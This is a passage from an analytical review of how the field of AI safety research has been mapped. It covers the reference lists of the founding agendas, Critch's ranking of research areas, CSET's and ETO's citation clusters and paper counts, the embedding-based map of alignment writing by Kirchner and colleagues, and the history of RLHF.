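On decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein cite philosophers such as Lewis and Joyce, mostly to argue that the problem remains unsolved. Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, although the copy is certain to make the same choice. They give Pearl's theory of causation as an example of this unsatisfactory reasoning. Amodei and colleagues also cite Pearl, but as a promising source of ideas about distributional shift, a difference that a citation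 network would not show.

Fourteen of the 56 references, or a quarter, are to publications by MIRI or its predecessor. The agenda was partly a guide to MIRI's more detailed reports, which helps explain the high share. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area.

The agenda also deliberately left out some subjects. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification, which proves that software does what its designers specified, absolutely crucial for very reliable programs, but they excluded it because an active community was already working on it. They also argued that advanced AI systems could safely take over research on vision and language, but not research on making themselves correctable. References to these fields are missing because of a choice about where MIRI should work, not because Soares and Fallenstein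 thought the fields irrelevant.

### Two centres, two answers

Of the 218 different works the two agendas cite, only eight appear in both lists, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.04. The overlap is weaker than that suggests, because Amodei and colleagues cite five of the eight only in the introduction or the survey of related efforts. They use the other three, Ng and Russell's paper, Bird and Layzell's account of an accidental radio, and Solomonoff's theory, in discussing their own problems. They cite several MIRI papers, but describe the institute's work as more philosophical than theirs.

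A search that starts from *Concrete Problems* therefore leads to reinforcement learning, statistics and control theory, while one that starts from MIRI's agenda leads to logic, probability and the philosophy of decisions. Choosing either text as the centre of the field determines much of what a map of the field will show. Co-citation analysis would hide this difference, because a later agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), cites both texts as sources for its definition of the problem.

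Reference lists contain mistakes, too. Amodei and colleagues cite Hansen's work on the method of moments alongside a chapter on networks from a handbook of economic sociology, which they almost certainly included by accident. Soares and Fallenstein refer readers interested in corrigibility (a machine's willingness to accept correction) to a paper listed in their references as one on logical uncertainty. These mistakes matter mainly for small fields, because a few stray references can skew their ratios.

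A reference list also can't show whether the authors knew of work they left out. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, says the earliest AI paper on "alignment" was Shapiro and Shachter's from 2002. Neither agenda cites it. The later authors may have arrived at the term independently, or picked it up from people who had read the paper.

### Critch's ranking

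Critch, an AI researcher who had also worked on agent foundations, judged which areas would be useful for existential safety, whether or not safety researchers had drawn on them. Existential safety means preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave each of ten areas scores out of 10 on three criteria. Helpfulness is the effect that further contributions to an area would have on existential safety, including any harm if other people misuse them. Educational value is what a researcher concerned about existential risk would learn from the area. Neglect is the shortage of technical progress compared with what he thought necessary. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

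| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
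| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch argues that governments rarely demand what companies can plausibly call impossible, so technical researchers help most by preparing ways to meet demands that society will make later. He gives a high score to interpretability, the study of how to make a system's reasoning understandable, because it lets outsiders check systems and could help rival countries agree on rules. Computational social choice, which designs algorithms for group decisions, could help societies govern large numbers of fast-moving AI systems. He hopes that researchers who work on holding AI systems accountable will come to demand accountability from AI companies too. He gives accountability a low educational score because little technical work on it exists.

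He gives his lowest scores to preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, and to robustness. Companies need both to sell products and will pay for them anyway, and in his view progress mostly brings powerful systems into use sooner. Agent foundations gets the highest educational score, but only 3 for helpfulness because people could use a better theory of decisions for harm as well as good. In a later review of the post, a reader named Raemon pointed out that this 3 seems to mean little effect, when it combines large possible benefits with large possible harms.

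Critch's scores run almost opposite to the emphasis in *Concrete Problems*. The paper has 63 references on distributional shift, which Critch scores 1. It has four on interpretability, which it includes in a list of related topics under the name "transparency", and Critch scores that 8. The scores and the citations can be consistent, because a field that has already contributed a great deal may still gain little from one more researcher. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he hardly deferred to other researchers in choosing them.

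### The replies

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, questioned the low score for robustness. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, such as a reliability of 4 and a speed of 6. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might instead release a product with a reliability of 6 and a speed of 4, which is safer for the public. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that companies wait for a fixed level, and research only helps them reach it earlier. The score depends largely on which account is more accurate, and neither researcher offered data on how companies decide.

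Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, used Critch's own standard to defend preference learning. He argued that governments will ask for properties such as fairness in ordinary, vague language. Engineers will then have to turn examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour into a training signal, which much preference-learning research tries to do, and check that the behaviour holds up in new situations, which is the aim of robustness research. The objection is good because Critch credits fairness and interpretability with helping to meet such demands but gives almost no credit to the tools for meeting them. Critch could still answer that companies would develop those tools without outside help.

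Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, disputed the high scores. Regulators already require medical equipment makers to document how they develop and test their products, and can block a sale if the process is poor. They could require the same of AI companies without any advance in interpretability, fairness or accountability research, so he ranked all three lower and corrigibility higher. His example shows that some oversight needs no new technology, though auditors will learn less from the documents if they can't tell why a system behaves as it does.

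Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, such as when established firms shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Vanessa Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that society-wide problems should come before aligning a single system with its user. She thought the choice depended on how hard each problem is, how fast each would progress anyway and whether one must be solved before the other.

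### What grew and what faded

Learning from human feedback started small and grew quickly. *Concrete Problems* cites a 2014 robotics paper by Daniel and colleagues that used direct human feedback as the reward. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training deep reinforcement learning systems on people's preferences, and companies later routinely used such feedback to train chatbots. Interpretability also became a major part of safety research.

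Robustness remained a separate topic, but its sources changed. Four of the six papers Critch recommends on it are about how neural networks can detect unfamiliar inputs, and none covers the econometrics that Amodei and colleagues had hoped to adapt. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later agenda that shares two authors with *Concrete Problems*, still listed robustness as one of four main problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and reducing hazards in deployment. Safe exploration, which *Concrete Problems* had treated separately, is not one of those four problems or one of Critch's ten areas.

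Agent foundations remained a small field. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half its time on a second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), on advanced machine learning systems. Many of that agenda's eight research areas were already attracting interest from the wider machine learning community. Four years later, Critch estimated that MIRI's few researchers still produced about half of the world's progress on agent foundations, and that academic work on the subject had hardly grown.

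## Georgetown's citation clusters of robustness, interpretability and reward learning

Checking reference lists by hand works for two agendas but not for thousands of papers. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET looked for safety research on CSET's Map of Science, which sorts the world's research papers into clusters whose members cite one another heavily. Their February 2022 brief covers interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system learns its objective, usually from people's behaviour or feedback, so nobody has to write it down.

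### From 25 search terms to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya started from three overviews of the field: an article by DeepMind, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature review by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. They used these to choose the three areas and 25 search terms (counting three spellings of "fail-safe"), then narrowed the clusters in three further steps.

| Step | Rule for keeping a cluster | Clusters left |
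|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose search terms | none | all |
| 2. Search the map | At least 5% of papers contain a search term, and at least 50% are AI papers | 42 |
| 3. Read 20–30 titles per cluster | The cluster seems to focus on a safety topic | 13 |
| 4. Read a random sample of titles and abstracts | At least 40% of papers seem relevant | 8 |

The 5% threshold is low so that a cluster can qualify even if most of its papers don't use the search terms. This also lets in many irrelevant clusters, and 29 of the 42 failed the title check, including some on spelling correction and electronic health records. "Error correction" and "transparency" were search terms, which probably explains why those clusters were included. The 50% rule removes clusters from other fields, such as engineering, where "safety margin" is a common phrase.

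Any threshold from 29% to 56% would have produced the same list as the 40% threshold, because the five clusters that failed had between 12% and 28% relevant papers and the eight that passed had at least 56%. The 5% rule probably matters more, because a safety topic spread thinly over many clusters will never reach it. Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese translations of the terms and found no further clusters, but they report no results for other thresholds.

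The choice of search terms also shaped the map. Toner and Acharya sensibly left "distributional shift" out of their keyword search because researchers use it throughout machine learning. But Amodei and colleagues cited far more outside work on distributional shift than on any other problem they discussed, much of it from statistics and econometrics. A search without the term is less likely to find the papers that drew on those fields.

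### Image classifiers and robots

The eight clusters hold 15,197 papers. Each estimate of relevance has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

| Area | What the papers are about | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
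| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Many methods for understanding models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
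| Reward learning | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% |

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system fail. The two most-cited robustness papers introduced the idea for images. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed an explanation for such errors. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the prestige of adversarial examples has led researchers to neglect related problems.

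Image recognition also dominates the early work on interpretability. The most-cited paper, Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), has more than twice as many citations as the next and gave researchers a way to see what the inner layers of an image-recognition network respond to. The European Union came a close second to the United States in this area. Toner and Acharya suggest that its 2016 privacy law may have encouraged the research, because lawyers were debating whether the law gave people a right to have automated decisions explained.

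Reward learning is rooted in older work in robotics. Its most-cited work is a 2009 survey by Argall and colleagues of how robots learn from demonstrations. The next two are papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Abbeel and Ng (2004) and by Ng and Russell (2000). Both founding agendas also used the Ng and Russell paper. Researchers were already publishing steadily on reward learning in the early 2010s, when work on robustness and interpretability had hardly begun.

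Georgetown's citation clusters show what papers are about, but not which fields they draw on, so they don't establish that computer vision feeds robustness and interpretability or that robotics feeds reward learning. The brief's lists of most-cited work include only papers inside the clusters. If robustness researchers relied heavily on an optimisation method from another cluster, the paper that introduced it could not appear on the list, however often they cited it. Images may also have been mainly a convenient way to test attacks, since anyone can see that a picture of a bus still shows one after it has been altered.

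The citation totals also don't show where the citations came from. Goodfellow and his co-authors' paper had more than 6,000 citations, and the three robustness clusters contain 6,154 papers, so many of the citations came from outside those clusters unless nearly every paper in them cited it. Toner and Acharya did not count references from the safety clusters to other clusters.

None of the eight clusters is mainly about language, partly because Toner and Acharya made the difficult decision to drop a shortlisted cluster of 548 language-processing papers. Some of these papers examined how neural networks represent language, which researchers study both to understand the models and to improve their performance. Toner and Acharya judged about 16% of the papers relevant but called that figure especially tentative.

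### Why reward learning was an awkward fit

All three reward-learning clusters belong to research on human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya expected this because reward learning mostly uses reinforcement learning, which they considered most common in robotics. The clusters' connection to safety was uncertain. Toner and Acharya had included reward learning because it could help when it is difficult to specify a goal that matches what the operator wants, but much of the research in the clusters had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

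Learning from demonstrations was the hardest case to decide. A robot watches a person do a task and tries to copy it, often without any attempt to describe the person's goals more fully. Toner and Acharya included this work but called the decision borderline. They excluded studies of robots' facial expressions and of how people react to different kinds of robot.

The difficulty arises because citations link papers with similar methods, whatever their authors' motives. An engineer who wants a robot arm to copy a movement and a safety researcher who worries about badly specified goals may use the same algorithm and cite the same papers. This mixture is useful for finding out where safety research gets its methods, because a field that supplies a technique would have developed it for its own reasons before safety researchers took it up.

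The relevance figures for reward learning are less reliable than the others, because the main text and the appendix give different figures for two of the three clusters. For the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback, the main text gives 81% and the appendix 56%. For the smallest cluster, the figures are 62% and 59%. The second gap is well within the margin of error, but the first is not, because the ranges would be 71–91% and 46–66%, which do not overlap. The brief does not explain the differences. Perhaps Toner and Acharya changed their minds about which papers on demonstrations to count and updated only one table. Both figures for the first cluster are above 40%, so it qualifies either way, but using the appendix's figures lowers the estimated number of relevant reward-learning papers from about 2,900 to about 2,550.

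### *Concrete Problems* among the futurists

The paper by Amodei and colleagues is not in any of the eight clusters. Toner and Acharya found it in another cluster, of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, which they describe in an appendix. That cluster includes philosophical work on AI risk, speculation about machines more intelligent than people, surveys of public opinion and a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of the cluster relevant to safety, which would have been just enough to pass the last test, but the cluster had already failed an earlier one because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI research.

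Its most-cited work by far is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil's popular book predicting that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within decades. *Concrete Problems* comes second, followed by Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Toner and Acharya think many of the citations to Moravec refer to his observation that abstract reasoning is easy for computers while seeing and moving are hard, which has little to do with safety.

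*Concrete Problems* itself cites mostly technical work, so it was probably put in the same cluster as Kurzweil because of the papers that cite it. The algorithm uses citations in both directions, and anyone writing generally about the dangers of AI is likely to cite both Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*. A researcher working on one of its five problems has less need to cite it and can cite the specialist literature directly. A paper's cluster can therefore depend more on the papers that cite it than on those it cites, and anyone who treated this cluster as "AI safety" would conclude that the field came from philosophy and futurism.

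### How learning from human feedback reached language models

One branch of reward learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots, so reward learning's later history is a good test of the map. In RLHF, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The main RLHF papers also state where their methods came from, which is direct evidence of borrowing that the clusters don't provide.

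Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. If the model predicts total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

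$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the chance is 88%. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model, and chess ratings work in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback, although nobody knew how to write a reward for it by hand.

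Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014), and that they asked for comparisons in a way similar to that of Wilson and colleagues (2012). The earlier systems handled much simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues regard making the approach work with deep neural networks as their main contribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also traces RLHF to this earlier research on learning from preferences.

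None of those predecessors is among the three most-cited works in CSET's reward-learning clusters, and two of those three works are about inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues mention that method as an alternative, but it requires someone to demonstrate the task, which is hard for people to do when the robot has many joints and a nonhuman shape. The map therefore found the right general area of research, but its most prominent papers came from a related line of work rather than the one that led to RLHF.

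*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) again used games, and combined comparisons with expert demonstrations. Atari games were useful because they have a true score, which the researchers could hide from the program and later use to check what it had learned.

A year later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied reward learning to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They noted that most reward learning had used simulated environments, and argued that people often express complex values in words. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and models trained with 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences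 from the article, possibly because some of the people comparing summaries used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues drew on language processing as well as reinforcement learning. They started with a model that had already learned from a large amount of text, an approach then new and successful in language research. They also used a penalty to keep training from spoiling the model's writing, for which they credit Jaques and colleagues, who had worked on generating music and dialogue:

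$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text that follows, and $r$ is the approval that the second model predicts. The original model produces $y$ with probability $\rho$, and the model in training produces it with probability $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerfulness would drift into incoherent text that scores well.

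*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied a similar method to summarizing Reddit posts, in repeated rounds of comparing summaries, training the reward model and improving the summaries. In March 2022, a month after CSET's brief, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to a wide range of written requests, using the much larger GPT-3. The 2022 paper cites both the 2017 and 2020 papers as sources of the method. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. It is now one of several stages in preparing a language model for use, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Another stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves performance on those kinds of problems.

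CSET's clusters date from before August 2021, so they could not show the surge of work on language models. Researchers published more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with output growing by 886%, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. None of the 13 shortlisted clusters was about training language models with human feedback, even though "human feedback" was one of the search terms. The date of the map is only part of the reason, because the first three papers in the move from games to language, from 2017, 2019 and 2020, already existed. Papers on this kind of training may have been too few to make up 5% of any language cluster. They may also have been in a general cluster on deep reinforcement learning, which Toner and Acharya warned could happen to reward-learning papers that use that technique.

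Recruiters who relied on the map would have gone to robotics. That was a reasonable place to find people who knew how to train systems from human feedback, but they would also have needed people from language processing, which supplied the models that made the method so widely useful.

### Clusters that no longer exist

CSET rebuilt the Map of Science in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their eight clusters but before they published the brief. The rebuild replaced all eight. Toner and Acharya list the most similar new cluster for each and call the matches fairly close, but they don't report how many papers the old and new clusters share. Readers can't tell from the brief whether the sizes and relevance figures would hold for the replacements.

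The map has changed further since then. After an update in December 2023, it had over 85,000 clusters (CSET, 2023). In 2025 ETO, the part of CSET that maintains the map, changed the clustering method. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that links had previously come from citations alone, and some clusters mixed very different subjects because one paper happened to cite another. One cluster that Toner and Acharya rejected mixed papers on interpretability, negotiation and English classes in this way. The new version also links papers with similar titles and abstracts. Its nearly 92,000 clusters do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

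According to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters, chance also affects the results. The algorithm makes random choices as it looks for groups of papers with many links inside the group and few to the outside, so its results can differ between runs. ETO therefore ran it five times and discarded any citation whose two papers shared a cluster in fewer than three of the runs. On average, fewer than 1% of papers now change clusters from one run to the next. This figure measures stability only when the papers and method stay the same, but the brief's clusters disappeared because of an update.

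Two of the current rules particularly disadvantage a young field. Papers less than 1,000 days old do not affect cluster boundaries, and ETO adds them to existing clusters afterwards. The boundaries in a map built at the end of 2025 therefore depend on papers published before about March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. ETO also dissolves any cluster with fewer than 50 papers, so a small safety topic becomes part of a larger neighbouring cluster. The boundaries then stay fixed until the next rebuild, and a separate guide, ETO's *Documentation* for the combined research and patent clusters, warns that users cannot track clusters over time.

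### Counting safety papers one by one

ETO now counts safety research with a program that classifies individual papers, which avoids the problem of disappearing clusters. It defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. This definition includes research on explainability and biased systems as well as robustness and alignment, so ETO's totals cover a much wider field than CSET's three areas. However, it normally excludes research agendas such as *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's agenda.

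ETO's staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the papers, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its paper database, the staff wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on words, dates or places of publication, to label more papers automatically. They then trained a statistical model on the results. In testing, 73% of the papers it marked as safety research really were, and it found 80% of the safety papers.

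Those scores probably overstate the program's accuracy. ETO chose papers for labelling partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, and its published scores imply that about 30% of the test papers were safety research. In AI research as a whole, the share is only a few per cent. The program therefore has many more unrelated papers to mislabel for each safety paper, and a larger share of the papers it picks out are likely to be mistakes.

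ETO has published three sets of counts, all for English-language papers. The first two are in *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The latest is on ETO's *AI safety* page, which gives counts and percentages by country, from which the approximate total can be calculated. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million papers.

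| Period | Safety papers | Share of AI research | Share with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | 21% |

The fall in the American share is at least partly an artefact. Thirty per cent of 45,000 papers is about 13,500, while the latest count for the United States is 11,829. Yet American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. ETO had meanwhile improved its data on authors' institutions, which probably explains much of the drop.

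Comparisons within one edition are more reliable than comparisons between editions. Safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI papers and 1.5% of Chinese ones, although China's figure is less certain because the data exclude work published only in Chinese. ETO also found that safety papers had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. This could be because other fields make heavy use of safety research or because safety researchers often cite one another, and the average doesn't show which.

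ETO already has much of the data needed to find out which machine learning subfields AI safety research draws on. For each cluster, it records the share of papers on various emerging subjects, the clusters its papers cite most, and the clusters that cite it most. Anyone with access to those records could select the clusters with a high share of safety papers and tally the parts of machine learning they cite. ETO's published analyses of safety research instead count papers, countries and organisations.

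## Alignment writing on forums and arXiv, sorted by its wording

Databases such as ETO's collect formal papers, but a lot of alignment research appears only as posts on the Alignment Forum, where researchers share and discuss ideas and results. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) put posts and papers on one map, sorted by wording. The map shows what alignment researchers write about. They also collected papers that alignment researchers cite, which are better evidence of where the field gets its ideas.

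### Where the papers and posts came from

The map covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before or instead of formal publication. Kirchner and colleagues also gathered newsletters, transcripts and other material for the dataset they released, but analysed only the two largest sources. Posts outnumber papers three to one, so the map mostly reflects the forum.

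The researchers started from a bibliography that Riedel and Deibel released in 2020, then added other papers by hand. Riedel and Deibel had tried to find every formal paper on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) that 17 organisations had produced since 2016. The organisations included DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Riedel and Deibel found about 360 items this way and collected about 570 more, less systematically, from earlier years, other organisations and informal formats. Only 106 items were Alignment Forum posts, and Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their analysis.

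That starting point affects the whole arXiv side of the map. A relevant paper from CHAI was much more likely to be on the list than a similar one from a university group with no ties to these organisations. Kirchner and colleagues were also strict about adding papers, to keep irrelevant ones to a minimum, so the list misses some relevant work.

### From wording to five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues joined each article's title and abstract and used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to turn the text into an embedding of 768 numbers. SPECTER's developers trained it to give similar embeddings to scientific papers that cite each other, so the embeddings also reflect which kinds of wording tend to go with a citation. They did not train it this way on forum posts, which seldom have abstracts and are often much more conversational than papers.

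A method called UMAP then reduced the embeddings to two coordinates. It finds each article's nearest neighbours and looks for a flat arrangement that keeps them close together. Kirchner and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 250, nearly 9% of the 2,845 articles, which brings out broad regions but loses detail. If a topic had only 50 articles, about 200 of each article's neighbours would have to come from other topics.

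To divide the articles into groups, they used an algorithm called k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the articles. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the following sum small:

$$W_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^{2},$$

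where $x$ is the position of an article in cluster $C_j$ and $\mu_j$ is that cluster's centre. The best possible sum falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero when every article has a cluster to itself, so the smallest sum is no guide to the right number. Kirchner and colleagues used the elbow method, which means looking for the point where extra clusters stop helping much. With invented sums of 100, 70, 48, 33, 22, 20 and 18 for one to seven clusters, the curve bends at five.

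Kirchner and colleagues also chose five clusters for the real data. Finding the bend is partly a matter of judgement, and k-means will divide any set of points into five groups, even if there are no gaps between the groups. They describe the map as a continuum of forum posts and arXiv papers, so the clusters may be parts of that continuum rather than five separate communities.

Kirchner and colleagues named the clusters last, by looking up the most prolific authors in each, skimming some of the articles and suggesting what the articles had in common.

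| Cluster | What the articles are about |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models |
| Alignment foundations | Formal concepts for reasoning about current and future AI systems |
| Value alignment | Finding out what people want and stopping systems from acting against it |
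| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical questions about advanced AI |

### Roboticists on arXiv, theorists on the forum

The leading authors in the agent cluster include Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all of whom have worked at Berkeley. Levine and Abbeel are known for robot learning, Dragan for human-robot interaction and Russell for inverse reinforcement learning. Like CSET's reward-learning clusters, this cluster therefore seems to draw on robotics and reinforcement learning.

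The agreement between the two maps is somewhat reassuring because they were made with different methods, but they cover some of the same people. Abbeel and Russell each co-wrote one of the three most-cited works in CSET's reward-learning clusters. Russell also founded CHAI, where Abbeel and Dragan were among the senior researchers, and CHAI is one of the organisations whose papers Riedel and Deibel tried to collect in full. Berkeley's roboticists were therefore more likely to appear on their map. In any case, the names are evidence only of who writes alignment papers.

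Most of the foundations cluster, which covers theory, is on the forum, while applied work is more often on arXiv. The cluster contains most of the field's seminal work, and its articles are divided less equally among authors than those of any other cluster. Kirchner and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all authors write the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one author writes nearly all of them. For example, if nine authors write one article each and a tenth writes 41, the coefficient is 0.72.

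Kirchner and colleagues conclude that foundations research is insular, poorly integrated with applied work and dependent on a few people. The Gini coefficient supports the claim about dependence on a few people, which also fits Critch's estimate that MIRI's small staff produced about half the progress on agent foundations. The evidence for poor integration is weaker because it comes from distances on the map. Kirchner and colleagues didn't report how often foundations posts link to applied papers or how many authors the two clusters share. At least one author, Stuart Armstrong, was prolific in all five clusters.

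The difference in format between posts and papers could also explain some of the distance, since Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the embeddings. If theorists mostly write posts and applied researchers mostly write papers, this bias would push them apart on the map even if they read each other's work. When Kirchner and colleagues later added more arXiv papers, the new papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

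### The papers that alignment papers cite

The most useful part of the dataset for tracing borrowed ideas is a list of 1,679 arXiv papers that alignment papers cite but that are not on the alignment list. Kirchner and colleagues used it to train a classifier to look for alignment papers they had missed, with the 707 alignment papers as examples of alignment research and the 1,679 as examples of other research. Their counts had shown alignment papers on arXiv declining in recent years, which they didn't believe. Riedel and Deibel had found a similar drop in technical safety papers for 2020 and suspected, among other things, that many recent papers were missing.

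The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest, where it achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means that a randomly chosen alignment paper had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen cited paper. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would reach 1. Accuracy would be misleading here, because labelling every paper "cited" would be right 70% of the time.

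An AUC of 0.75 means that the classifier ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round. One possible reason is that alignment papers read like the work they build on. A paper on safe exploration, for example, shares its vocabulary with earlier reinforcement learning papers and may differ from them mainly in its purpose. *TAI safety research*, a set of labelled papers for testing classifiers, includes a paper by Yarats and colleagues on a reinforcement learning method that they say withstands noisy observations. This sounds like robustness research, but the paper is labelled "not TAI safety research".

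Another possibility is that the classifier was weak. It used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods available, and had fewer than 600 alignment papers to learn from. SPECTER's embeddings also make the task harder for any classifier, because SPECTER is trained to place papers close to the ones they cite, and those are the papers the classifier has to tell apart.

The labels probably lowered the score too. The alignment list was strict, so some of the 1,679 cited papers must be alignment papers that were left off it. The test counted a high score for one of those papers as an error, even though it was correct. Researchers could estimate how much each of these problems matters by asking people to rate a sample of the same papers without seeing the labels. If people did much better than 0.75, the problem would be the classifier. If they did no better, either the labels are wrong or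 the boundary really is blurred.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added those that scored above 75%, which turned the apparent decline into rapid growth. But arXiv has separate sections for machine learning, vision, language and robotics, and the search could find papers from those subfields only if their authors had also listed them under artificial intelligence. The larger collection is therefore a poor guide to which subfields matter most.

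Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the 1,679 cited papers by subfield, although it would be the closest thing in this dataset to a measure of borrowing. It shouldn't be difficult to produce, because the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a volunteer-maintained successor with 14,271 documents, has fields for a paper's arXiv categories and its bibliography. The categories would separate vision, language and robotics, but reinforcement learning has no category of its own, so someone would have to pick out those papers by their wording or by hand.

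The list of cited papers is also probably far from complete. It contains about 2.4 papers for every alignment paper, whereas *Concrete Problems* alone has 170 references, though some of the difference arises because alignment papers often cite the same works. The list covers only arXiv, so it would also miss most of the older statistics, control theory and philosophy that the two founding agendas cite. A breakdown of the list would therefore exaggerate the contribution of recent machine learning.

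### An earlier count with more fuzzy logic than reinforcement learning

In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used keyword searches to count safety papers from 1985 to 2019, defining safety broadly enough to include AI ethics and policy. They adjusted their searches in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar.

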